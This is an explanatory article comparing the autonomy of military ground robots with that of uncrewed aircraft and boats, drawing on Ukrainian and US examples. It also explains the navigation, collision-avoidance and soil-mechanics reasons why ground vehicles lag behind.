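# Why military ground vehicles have become autonomous more slowly than aircraft and boats

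## What autonomy means here and where land, air and sea stand

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, drives on land with nobody aboard. Armed forces have had small ones for decades, mainly for finding and disposing of mines and homemade bombs. Newer ones haul ammunition and food, bring back wounded soldiers, or carry a weapon. They have become ordinary equipment in Ukraine, where they carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Remote operators are still central to the work.

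Uncrewed aircraft and uncrewed surface vessels (USVs, boats or ships with nobody aboard) became autonomous earlier and to a greater degree than ground vehicles. Many of them can hold a course, follow a route and wait at a spot while the operator does something else. Most military ground robots still need somebody to drive them. This is slightly surprising because, unlike an aeroplane, a ground vehicle can usually just stop when its software can't determine what to do.

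The difference is one of degree, though, because many of the aircraft and boats used in war also have a remote pilot. The obvious example is the FPV drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its own camera, often as a one-way weapon. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke without sending infantry, using armed and explosive ground robots alongside surveillance and minelaying drones. *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) describes those drones as remote-controlled. Still, aircraft and boats more often let the operator hand over control to the machine than ground vehicles do.

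### Uncrewed and autonomous

A vehicle is uncrewed if nobody is on board and autonomous if it steers itself. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a Harvard Belfer Center paper on American military ground vehicles, says that writers often confuse the two terms. It treats all autonomous ground vehicles as uncrewed but notes that many uncrewed ones are not autonomous. This rule does not always hold at sea, where a vessel can steer itself with people on board. Military Embedded Systems reported that the crew aboard one ship in the US Navy's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme, a trial of large self-steering vessels, took the helm only a few times on the voyage to the Pacific coast.

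Another confusion comes from weapons law and policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is about shooting. It covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A robot could drive itself across a field with a gun that only a human can fire, or software could pick the targets while a human steered. Even within the weapons debate the term has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026. Here autonomy means driving, flying or sailing. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also uses the word this way for ground vehicles in *Uncrewed Ground Systems*.

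A human and a machine can divide the steering in several ways. The definitions in the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) are old but still usable. NIST, the US standards institute, compiled them with engineers from the armed forces and industry.

In teleoperation, a human continuously steers a vehicle from a distance through a data link. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how Ukrainian troops turned an old armoured personnel carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and drove it into Russian lines. Nobody was inside, but nothing about the vehicle was autonomous. NIST also counts it as teleoperation when the operator gives the vehicle small goals one after another, for example by repeatedly clicking on a point ten metres ahead.

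Waypoint navigation is travel through a list of set positions without a human steering between them, as when a patrol boat circles a harbour through four stored positions. NIST's definition of a waypoint includes a tolerance, the distance by which the vehicle may miss the point and still count as having passed it. A five-metre miss that is harmless in open water can put a vehicle in the ditch on a farm track. Waypoint navigation requires only the list and a way for the vehicle to know its own position, so the vehicle doesn't have to see anything. The AI Kit from Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, is a ground product near this end of the range. According to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026), the robot can continue along its route or return to base if a hill or jamming (radio interference meant to break a control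 link or satellite navigation) cuts off the operator.

In supervised autonomy, software carries out a task while a human watches and can take over. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with no one steering while the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. Troops had already scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map from the scan.

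NIST defines full autonomy as a vehicle completing its assigned mission without human intervention, "within a defined scope", while adapting to conditions. A fully autonomous supply robot, for example, would receive only a destination, find its own way there, go round a crater that wasn't there the day before, unload and return with nobody watching. Whether a vehicle meets the definition depends heavily on the scope. Luber and Navas mention autonomous haul trucks that energy companies run continuously on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. Those trucks may come close to full autonomy on those roads, but the same software would presumably fail in a Ukrainian tree line.

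Some arrangements fall between these categories. In a leader-follower convoy, a human drives the first truck and the rest follow by themselves. According to NIST, this is easier because the followers rely on the driver in front to find a safe route. The US Army began fitting trucks with kits for this in 2017.

Newman (2020), writing for the vertical-flight industry in *Coming to Terms*, argued that "levels of autonomy" is an unsound phrase because autonomy is binary: a person or machine either performs a task without supervision or doesn't. That seems right for a single task but much less useful for a mission, which contains many tasks. The Ukrainian robot steered itself along its scanned route, but it did not choose the route, and people watched for mines. NIST described a system along three axes: how independent it is of humans, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its environment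 is. By that standard, the claim that a vehicle is "90% autonomous" is incomplete unless it includes what the vehicle was doing and where.

### Three ways to measure it

Developers and armed forces mostly reach for one of three numbers.

One measure is the average distance between interventions, which is the length of the drive divided by the number of times a human takes control from the driving software, for any reason. The result depends heavily on the ground, and also on the safety operator, since a nervous operator produces a worse score than a relaxed one in an identical vehicle. A two-second correction and a half-hour rescue each count as one intervention.

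Another measure is the share of the mission that the vehicle completes without human steering. It reflects how long a human was in control but not how often the vehicle needed help, so it can easily rank vehicles differently from distance per intervention. Suppose two robots drive the same 20-kilometre route. A human takes over the first robot five times, for 100 metres each time, and the second once, for 5 kilometres. The first drives 97.5% of the route itself, at 4 kilometres per intervention, while the second drives 75%, at 20 kilometres per intervention. Which one is better depends on whether the operator minds frequent interruptions more than one long stint at the controls.

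A high autonomous share can also leave out the hardest part of the trip. The US Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) announced that the vessel Nomad had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf coast to the West Coast, 98% of it in autonomous mode. The other 2% is about 88 nautical miles, and Nomad went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. The canal is narrow, busy and full of obstacles, which makes it the part of the voyage most like driving on land. The Navy also gave the 98% as a share of distance, while Janes, the defence publisher, gave it as a share of time, and the two differ for a ship that slows down in confined water.

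The last measure is the number of operators per vehicle, which armies care about most because it determines whether robots reduce the number of people needed. Ideally, one operator would control several vehicles in the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, Luber and Navas write. But the ratio depends on who is counted. In NIST's scheme, a supervisor can watch several robots and assign an operator to any that gets stuck, so a count of "one person, five robots" may leave out those operators. The ratio can also stay the same while the driving improves. On the scanned 20-kilometre route, the software took over the steering, but the crew still had to watch for threats.

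None of the three can be worked out from a typical headline figure. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported on 2 December that Tencore was calling a 17-hour front-line operation with its AI Kit a world first. In an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only "maybe" about its first combat mission, in the summer. Seventeen hours on a front-line route is a real advance on what ground robots were doing a year or two ago, but the duration alone doesn't show how many interventions there were or how many people were involved.

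### Three kinds of lag

"Ground robots are behind" can mean that they drive themselves less well (a technical gap), that armed forces use fewer of them (a fielding gap), or that they do support work while aircraft and boats do the fighting (a role gap). People tend to confuse these gaps, but evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

On land, the use of robots has grown much faster than their ability to drive themselves. Ukraine's defence ministry counts over 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, but that total includes missions by teleoperated robots as well as self-driving ones. The role gap can also narrow without better software, since the exploding personnel carrier was a combat vehicle with a human at the controls. Ground robots given combat roles don't always succeed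 in them. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines with no soldiers alongside, and Russian drones beat them, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

At sea, by contrast, autonomous steering was well ahead of procurement. Nomad and its sister ship Ranger had each made the long passage to the Pacific by the middle of 2021, but they were only two converted commercial supply vessels, as Seapower's *Ghost Fleet Overlord USV Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit to the Pacific* notes. That July, Janes quoted a congressional research report saying that the Navy, under pressure from Congress, had restructured its plan for large uncrewed vessels to allow more time before serial production.

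In the air, FPV drones took on a central combat role with pilots controlling them by hand for the whole flight. Even without autopilots, aircraft would lead in how widely they are fielded and what role they play.

Published assessments agree that land is behind but agree less about the sea. Alexander (2020), in *Unmanned on the ground*, published by Janes, wrote that nearly 100 countries had developed or acquired uncrewed aircraft over two decades, while land and sea systems had "largely not kept pace". Alexander's example of progress at sea was Sea Hunter, a 40-metre self-piloting trimaran for tracking submarines, which was still in trials. UNIDIR's primer, which draws on interviews from October 2021 to February 2022, instead ranks ground systems as less developed than both air and maritime ones. The two assessments are compatible if Alexander was mostly describing deployment and UNIDIR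 mostly technology, though neither makes that distinction. *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, does not compare land with air or sea, but describes a significant gap between the ideal uses of ground robots and their present technical capability.

Teleoperation is still the starting point for the US Army's next robotic load carrier. James Chaney, an Army acquisition officer who specialises in robotics, wrote in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the vehicle is meant to move from teleoperation "toward greater autonomy".

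### The proposed causes

Chaney's explanation for the difference begins with physics. Airspace is continuous, open and mostly empty, so a remote pilot, or satellite positioning with fairly simple collision avoidance, can handle navigation. The ground has slopes, vegetation, trenches, debris, mud, snow and rubble. Chaney adds that this clutter also hides and protects a vehicle, which is a large part of why an army would want a robot there. The places where ground robots are most useful are therefore likely to be among the hardest to drive through.

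UNIDIR's longer, overlapping list includes rough and unpredictable terrain, sensors that have to cope with dirt, dust and rain, dependence on satellite navigation, data links that an enemy can jam, and the large amount of energy that ground vehicles use. Luber and Navas accept that driving off-road is harder than driving on roads, but put much more weight on institutions: slow acquisition, equipment that doesn't work together, and a military culture that resists the change. They are advocates who want the Pentagon to stop buying ground vehicles that lack autonomous capabilities, and Luber has worked at Anduril, a defence company that sells autonomy software. Some evidence supports them, since software from commercial highway trucks has driven a military pickup. Cost is also a factor. When the Army paused the Robotic Combat Vehicle in May 2025, it called the programme expensive and too focused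 on hardware.

That leaves five possible explanations: terrain, perception, communications, cost, and doctrine and procurement. If terrain and perception are the main obstacles, robots should first drive themselves in places where those problems have already been solved, as they did on the laser-scanned route and the private haul roads. If procurement is the main obstacle, Ukraine should have overcome it by buying robots quickly during the war, but its operators are still driving them. Poor communications alone should push armies towards autonomy, because a bad data link makes remote driving worse, unless the jamming that cuts the link also blocks the satellite signal the robot uses to find its position.

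## How aircraft and boats navigate without a human at the controls

### Steering through empty air

Many times a second, an aircraft's autopilot estimates the aircraft's position and tilt, compares them with the planned route, and moves the control surfaces (or, on a quadcopter, changes the motor speeds) to reduce the difference.

The position estimate combines sensors with opposite weaknesses. Gyroscopes and accelerometers respond to movement almost instantly, but their small errors add up. A satellite receiver updates only a few times a second and its readings vary by a few metres, but those errors don't grow over time. A program, usually some version of the Kalman filter, predicts the next position from the motion sensors, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards each new satellite fix, moving it further when the fix is more reliable.

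The comparison mostly comes down to one number: the sideways distance $e$ between the aircraft and the line it should be flying along. Suppose a small drone flies north at 20 metres per second in a wind of 5 metres per second from the west. If it points due north, the wind carries it 5 metres east every second, so it has to point about 14.5 degrees into the wind to hold the line. A correction simply proportional to $e$ would never quite get there, because the drone would have to stay some distance off the line to keep pointing into the wind. Many autopilots therefore also add up the past error, and soften the correction when the error is already shrinking:

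$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the change in heading, and engineers find the three constants by tuning the aircraft. Faster control loops then turn the heading into a bank angle, and the bank angle into movements of the control surfaces.

The formula does not account for the surroundings, and at 300 metres there are few obstacles. Whoever plans the route picks a height above the tallest hill and mast along it, so the main collision risk is another aircraft. The same loop would run on a ground robot, but it would steer the robot precisely along the line even if a tree stood in the way.

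### Waiting, coming home and coping without satellites

A quadcopter can wait by hovering, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it waits by flying in a circle. The circle's radius is $v^2/(g \tan\varphi)$, where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\varphi$ is the bank angle. At 25 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 110 metres.

An aircraft can also handle a lost radio link fairly easily. If the autopilot receives no message from the operator for a set time, it switches to a procedure that the crew chose before take-off. The aircraft might continue on its route, circle for a few minutes in case the link comes back, or climb to a set height and fly straight home. Climbing takes it over any obstacles and often restores the link, because radio works better from higher up. A ground robot can't count on going straight home, because a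 river might be in the way, but it can retrace its tracks if nothing has changed along them.

An aircraft or boat needs to know its position to navigate by itself, and jamming that breaks the link to its operator may well block the satellite positioning signal too. Motion sensors can replace that signal only briefly because their position errors grow with time. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

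Map matching corrects the drift with a downward-facing camera and a stored satellite picture. The rough position narrows the search to one patch of the picture. Software uses the heading and height to rotate and scale the camera frame to match the patch. It then slides the frame across the patch and scores the similarity at each spot, or matches distinctive points such as road junctions and the corners of buildings. The software feeds the best match into the filter like a satellite-navigation fix, unless it is implausibly far from the predicted position. American cruise missiles used a similar method decades ago, comparing radar measurements of the ground's height with a stored elevation map.

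The method works badly over open water, fresh snow and large plain fields, and heavy shelling can make the satellite picture out of date. Height still helps, because from 300 metres the ground looks much as it does from a satellite, and a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 350 metres wide. A camera on a ground robot mostly shows the sides of trees and walls, which barely appear in a satellite picture.

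Automated final approach is a much narrower function. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software keeps it in view and steers towards it, so the drone doesn't need the link for the last stretch. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in the comparison, and pilots may not use the two kinds of drone in the same conditions. Even half that gain would be large. But Ukrainian forces were only starting to buy such drones in 2024, when they ordered 10,000 and the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.

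### Why open water is easy

A boat's autopilot has even less to do, because the surface is nearly flat and the software controls only heading and speed. Charts already mark most of the fixed hazards. Radar also detects other ships far enough away to give a slow-moving boat time to react. Two vessels six nautical miles apart and closing at a combined 25 knots have over 14 minutes before they meet. By contrast, a ground robot moving at 5 metres per second has two seconds before it reaches a ditch that its camera detects ten metres ahead.

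International rules require most large ships to carry the Automatic Identification System, a transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. Warships can switch it off and many small boats don't have it, so an uncrewed vessel still needs its own sensors. Sea Hunter, the US Navy's self-piloting trimaran, has three kinds of radar along with satellite and inertial navigation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Systems Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*.

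With a ship's position and speed, software can calculate how close it will come. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the ship's position relative to the boat and $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity, the two are closest at time

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}$$

and the distance between them at that moment is $|\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}t|$. Take a boat heading north at 10 knots, with a ship four nautical miles ahead and three to the right, heading west at 8 knots. They will be closest in about 23 minutes, at roughly 290 metres, which is much too close for a large ship.

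The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, then determine which vessel should move. When two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right gives way, so here the boat should slow down or turn right and pass behind. Two vessels meeting head-on both turn right. An overtaking vessel keeps clear. The vessel with priority holds its course and speed, unless the other fails to act. These rules help programmers because they make the other ship's behaviour fairly predictable.

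Some of the collision rules are harder to program. A powered boat has to give way to a vessel that is fishing or can't manoeuvre properly, so the software has to identify the type of vessel it has met. A captain must also depart from the rules when that is necessary to avoid immediate danger, and the rules refer to the ordinary practice of seamen, for which there is no formula. Even so, current boats follow the rules well enough for long trials among real traffic. In 2026 a T38 Devil Ray, an 11.6-metre boat made by the American company MARTAC, operated autonomously for eight days 400 nautical miles off California. It followed the collision rules around stationary and moving vessels, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*. People supervised it remotely, but no escort accompanied it.

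### Long voyages and the people behind them

Sea Hunter made the first well-known autonomous ocean passage in 2018, from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. Nobody lived aboard, but Seapower's *Sea Hunter MDUSV Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy* reports that people from an escort vessel boarded very briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. *Robots on the High Seas* notes that the return leg took ten days, with no input from human navigators or mechanics. In 2026, after taking part in the RIMPAC naval exercise, Sea Hunter again traveled the more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. Leidos (2026), the company that built it, described the passage as autonomous. The company counts over 200,000 nautical miles of autonomous operation across its vessels and software, but doesn't say how many times people intervened.

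Defiant is a 55-metre ship from the No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers left out everything a crew would need. In September 2025 it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, from Washington state to Port Hueneme in California, and another 1,000 by the end of the month, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. DARPA's stated aim is up to a year at sea without human intervention.

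China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026) reported in July that a Chinese vessel of the 100-tonne class had completed a 4,206-kilometre autonomous round trip between Zhoushan and Sanya. The article describes the trip as a record, but China Daily is a state newspaper, so that claim deserves some caution. *Autonomous sailing robot completes Atlantic crossing after 127 days* (Mason, 2026) describes a sailing robot 1.2 metres long that crossed the Atlantic without human intervention. A boat that size can't carry much radar or computing power, which suggests that a vessel needs to detect little in mid-ocean.

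Most uncrewed naval voyages still involve many people on shore. Even on Nomad's largely autonomous voyage, Navy staff ran the mission remotely from an operations centre, according to The Maritime Executive's *Second Long-Range Test for U.S. Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2021). In 2025 Lightfish, a small solar-powered boat, crossed from South Carolina to Portugal in 62 days, according to NIWC Atlantic (2026), the Navy centre that ran the project. The centre's engineers monitored the boat around the clock, and at least twice a day one Navy fleet handed over command to another, according to Hagen's *Success at Sea* (2025). An officer at the finish in Portugal said that people underestimate how much human involvement unmanned operations require.

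People who work with uncrewed ships often worry about the machinery. The visitors to Sea Hunter came to look at its electrics and engines. DARPA calls reliability "the new hardest problem" for a ship with nobody aboard to maintain it. After its first voyages, Defiant spent the winter in Long Beach for engineering changes. In November 2026 the ship was due for a new electrical system that can restart high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to take a technician, according to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026). The navigation software wasn't finished either, since DARPA was still running acceptance trials on improvements to it in March 2026, but it must have been well advanced for DARPA to consider reliability the harder problem.

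### Where it stops being easy

Low flight suggests that empty space, rather than the air itself, makes autonomy easier for aircraft. A quadcopter flying two metres above the ground in a wood has the same autopilot and the same freedom to move in three dimensions as one at 300 metres, but it navigates less well. A satellite positioning error of a few metres is wider than many gaps between trees, and leaves make reception worse. The drone therefore has to detect obstacles by itself, and quickly. At 10 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, plus perhaps two more for the software to react. At 12 metres, a wire 5 millimetres thick covers well under half a pixel in a wide-angle image 1,280 pixels across.

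Ukraine's experience with FPV drones fits this pattern. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar said that AI on these drones is mainly used to overcome jamming, but is hard to develop. Ukrainian developers found it much simpler to attach the drone to a fibre-optic cable, which protects the pilot's connection so that the pilot doesn't have to be replaced. The automated approach to a target is a weak counterexample, because the drone normally crosses only a short stretch of open air.

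Clutter probably explains only part of the difference, because even in the same wood an aircraft has an easier job than a ground robot. Skydio, an American manufacturer, has for years sold camera drones that can follow a person through woodland without a pilot. These drones only have to find empty space. A ground robot also has to work out whether the grass hides a hole and whether the mud will hold its weight, and it can't go up when the way ahead is blocked.

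Harbours are the closest equivalent at sea to a wood. Newer vessels have relied less on manual control in confined water than Nomad did in the Panama Canal. Defiant docked, undocked, and entered and left the harbour at Port Hueneme several times under its own software. Corsair boats, built by the American company Saronic, completed more than 30 autonomous harbour transits during a test covering over 4,500 nautical miles, according to MarineLink. Saronic's operators worked continuously during the test, some on land and some on support boats. Repeated trips in and out of a harbour the team knows are also easier than a first visit to a busy foreign port.

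In rough seas, waves produce radar echoes that can hide a small boat, cameras swing with the hull, and the swell pushes the bow off course. The T38 held its speed and heading in swells of more than two metres, and DARPA's programme manager says Defiant can operate in sea state 5, with waves of up to about four metres, without losing performance. Bad weather makes it harder for the autopilot to steer, but the open ocean still has very few obstacles.

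Radio hardly works underwater, so a submerged vehicle has neither satellite positioning nor a radio link to a pilot. Sound travels well, but it takes more than three seconds to cover five kilometres, and over such distances it carries far too little data for live video. An underwater vehicle therefore has to steer itself unless it trails a cable. This is about the clearest case of bad communications leading to autonomy, which is practical here partly because most of the water is empty.

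### Combat aircraft and boats in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* describes their software as two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy directs it as a weapon. The Air Force can update or replace the tactics without changing the flight controls, largely because basic flying is a well-defined problem. Separating the two layers would be much harder for a ground robot, because picking a safe path across a field is already a large part of its mission.

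These uncrewed jets advanced quickly in 2026, at least in tests. In July one fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, and Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to an uncrewed FQ-44, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in November several of the jets flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI. The October test still had one human for one uncrewed jet, but that human was also flying a fighter, which would hardly have been possible if the uncrewed jet had needed continuous steering.

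Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had deployed on 8 October 2026 with a medium-sized uncrewed vessel, the first such group to do so. The Navy wouldn't name the vessel (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*), but Leidos had said a month earlier that its Seahawk was operating with that group. Leidos lists collision avoidance and following waypoints without satellite positioning among Seahawk's functions.

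Ukraine's naval drones have seen far more combat, and humans mostly steer them. A military intelligence unit controls the Magura boats from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, according to The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025). The Independent also reported that a crew in a van operates the security service's boat, the Sea Baby, from a bank of screens. Crews normally pilot the Sea Baby remotely, but it can carry on autonomously when jamming disrupts communications, according to Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything including Black Sea robo boats* (2026).

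The boats that drove Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea were mainly teleoperated. Bondar told the CSIS audience that the connection used to be the obstacle for sea drones, and that Ukraine overcame it with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Russia's naval drones also depend on Starlink. A Ukrainian defence ministry adviser says Russia has no other way to control them at long range, according to *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

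Open water is easy to cross, so boat operators probably don't need the joystick for that. The commander of the Magura unit told The Independent that the operator and AI still share the work of finding a target, and that future boats should search by themselves and tell civilian ships from military ones. Most FPV drones also still need one pilot each, and CSIS found that humans still made engagement decisions even where software handled some of the flying. An autopilot can handle the transit of a boat or aircraft even when a human is needed for the attack, but with a ground robot, the transit is usually what keeps the operator busy.

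## How terrain limits a ground vehicle

The trip is difficult partly because mud, slopes and ditches can stop a vehicle, whether the driver is a soldier in the cab, a remote operator or a program.

### Why mud stops a vehicle that crossed the same field dry

A vehicle moves forward by pushing soil backwards, so it can push only as hard as the soil can resist before it gives way. Gerhart (2004), in *The Bekker Model Analysis for Small Robotic Vehicles*, writing for the US Army's vehicle command, gives the maximum push as

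$$H = cA + W\tan\varphi$$

Here $c$ is the soil's cohesion (how strongly it sticks together), $A$ is the area of track or tyre touching the ground, $W$ is the vehicle's weight, and $\varphi$ is the soil's friction angle. Dry sand has almost no cohesion, so a heavier vehicle can push harder. Saturated clay has almost no friction, so only the cohesion and the contact area matter.

Suppose a 300-kilogram robot has 0.3 square metres of track on the ground. It can push with about 1,700 newtons on dry sand with a friction angle of 30 degrees, and with 1,500 on wet clay with a cohesion of 5 kilopascals. Adding 200 kilograms of ammunition raises the limit on sand to 2,800 newtons but leaves it at 1,500 on clay, and the heavier robot also sinks deeper and needs more force to move. Once the soil's resistance equals the available push, the robot stops, and spinning its tracks mostly digs it in.

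How far a vehicle sinks into soil depends largely on its ground pressure, which is its weight divided by its contact area. The robot exerts about 10 kilopascals when empty and 16 when loaded, while a battle tank exerts roughly 100.

Army engineers measure soil strength by pushing a small metal cone into the ground. The force divided by the area of the cone's base is the cone index, according to *Soil Strength*, the documentation of a US Army soil model. Because traffic changes the soil, engineers also pound a sample 100 times with a hammer and work out how much of the strength remains, which gives the rating cone index. Each type of vehicle needs a minimum rating cone index for a given number of passes and may get stuck on weaker soil.

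Water lowers the rating cone index quickly. On the standard curve for a sticky, fine-grained clay, the index is about 89 when the water content is 30% by weight and about 41 at 40%. A 105-millimetre howitzer needs an index of at least 21 for a single pass and 49 for fifty. It could therefore cross the drier clay fifty times, but the wetter clay might fail after the first few crossings. Real soils vary widely from the curve. Repeated passes still matter in Ukraine, where ground robots tend to drive the same routes over and over, according to *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, an account of front-line visits by Korshak, the Kyiv Post's military correspondent.

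It's less clear how well these methods work for small robots. *Proposal of Evaluation of Robotic Devices Trafficability, in Low-Endurable Terrain* (Ilkström Kravcov, Cibulová and colleagues, 2024) applied the Army's cone-index formulas to three bomb-disposal robots. The results matched experiments well for the tracked robots and less well for the wheeled one. *Scalability of Classical Terramechanics Models for Lightweight Vehicle Applications* tested a different kind of soil model and found it inaccurate for light vehicles, even after allowing for uncertainty in its inputs. Soil measurements also go out of date as soon as the weather changes, so a week-old soil map may not help much after a night of rain.

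Gerhart considers tracks better than wheels off-road because they grip better and spread the weight more widely. Korshak's Ukrainian sources agreed that tracked vehicles can go more places, but said wheels handle wet black mud better. They may differ because Gerhart's calculation leaves out the resistance from soil caught in the running gear. A ground-robot commander says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* that this soil clogs running gear after rain. Repairmen from the commander's battalion say in 24 Канал's *Болото, оптоволокно и еще 70 тысяч на доработки* (2026) that in practice both kinds get stuck, and that vehicles with little ground clearance have the most trouble.

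Frost can make mud passable. Soldiers interviewed by the news agency РБК-Україна for *Мороз* said that wet soil carries more weight once it freezes properly, but that a thaw can undo this, especially in the south, where temperatures hover around zero. Snow hides obstacles, and a single storm can leave 30 centimetres of it. A robot with less than about 10 centimetres of clearance then has to ride on top of the snow because it can't reach the ground.

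### Slopes and rollover

On a slope, part of a vehicle's push goes to counteracting gravity. The loaded robot on wet clay needs about 1,270 of its 1,500 newtons to hold itself on a 15-degree slope, which leaves 230 to overcome the mud's resistance. It can't climb a 20-degree slope unless it drops its cargo. On dry sand, the limit is a little under 30 degrees with or without cargo, because the extra weight increases the grip and the backward pull in the same proportion.

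A vehicle can also tip over sideways. In a turn, the sideways force acts at the centre of gravity and tries to rotate the vehicle about its outer wheels, while its weight holds it down. The two balance when the lateral acceleration reaches

$$a = \frac{g\,t}{2h}$$

where $t$ is the track width (the distance between the left and right wheels) and $h$ is the height of the centre of gravity. A robot with a track width of 0.8 metres and a centre of gravity 0.5 metres up would tip at 0.8 g, or 7.8 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, it reaches that in a turn with a radius of about 13 metres. If a casualty or a machine gun on top raises the centre of gravity to 0.8 metres, the limit falls to 0.5 g and the radius grows to 20 metres.

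The same ratio, $t/2h$, is the tangent of the steepest side slope on which the robot can stand, which is 39 degrees in the first case and 27 in the second. A side slope also reduces how sharply the robot can turn uphill. On a 20-degree slope, the robot with the lower centre of gravity can take only about 0.34 g of lateral acceleration in such a turn before it tips.

All this assumes a rigid vehicle on smooth ground, so the real limit is lower. The body leans outwards on its suspension, the downhill wheels sink, and a bump can throw one side upwards. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, photographed a vehicle's wheels leaving the ground when it was driving at only 5 metres per second. They argue that software which only limits lateral acceleration misses every rollover that starts with a bump or a bank of earth. Their own software calculates how much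 energy it would take to tip the vehicle. The example robot's centre of gravity has to rise 14 centimetres before it is above the wheels on one side, or 9 centimetres with the high load. In 9,900 simulated and 48 physical trials, their method produced fewer rollovers than a leading existing one.

Tipping over in a turn is currently more of a problem for fast research vehicles than for Ukrainian robots. The fastest Ukrainian robot that Korshak had heard of did about 10 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the example robot would have to turn within a metre to tip over. It is much more likely to roll over by dropping a wheel into a shell hole.

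### Why small robots face rougher ground

A truck with 40 centimetres of ground clearance can drive along ruts 20 centimetres deep, but a robot with 15 centimetres catches its underside on the ridge between them, and its wheels barely touch the bottom. Talon, one of the tracked robots in the Czech experiments, has 7 centimetres of clearance.

*AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a research vehicle sized partly for ground clearance. A common one-tenth-scale chassis has 30 millimetres of clearance, so it has to drive around taller rocks and roots. AlphaTruck, at one-fifth scale, has 107 millimetres and can often drive over them. A smaller vehicle therefore needs more steering on the same trail.

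The size of a vehicle also limits the steps and trenches it can cross. A free-rolling wheel can't climb a step as high as its axle, because at that height pushing it forward gives it no lift. A driven wheel or a track can climb higher steps if it grips the edge. At a trench, the front of the vehicle has to reach the far side before the centre of gravity passes the near edge. A vehicle with its weight in the middle can therefore cross a gap of no more than about half its length, so a robot a metre long falls into many infantry trenches that a tank would drive across.

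Heavier vehicles cope better with vegetation. A tank can flatten a sapling that a small robot has to go round. US Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Tropic Testing of Vehicles* (1978) includes tests of driving over single trees, groups of trees and grassland. Another obstacle, on the front line in Ukraine, is the kilometres of optical fibre that drones leave behind. Repairmen say the fibre winds around wheels and tracks and often disables them.

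Water can reach the motors and electronics, and even a well-sealed robot loses grip as it starts to float. When a 300-kilogram robot's hull displaces 150 litres of water, its wheels carry only half its weight. Rubble is also hard to cross, because the blocks can be taller than the wheels and may shift when the robot climbs on them.

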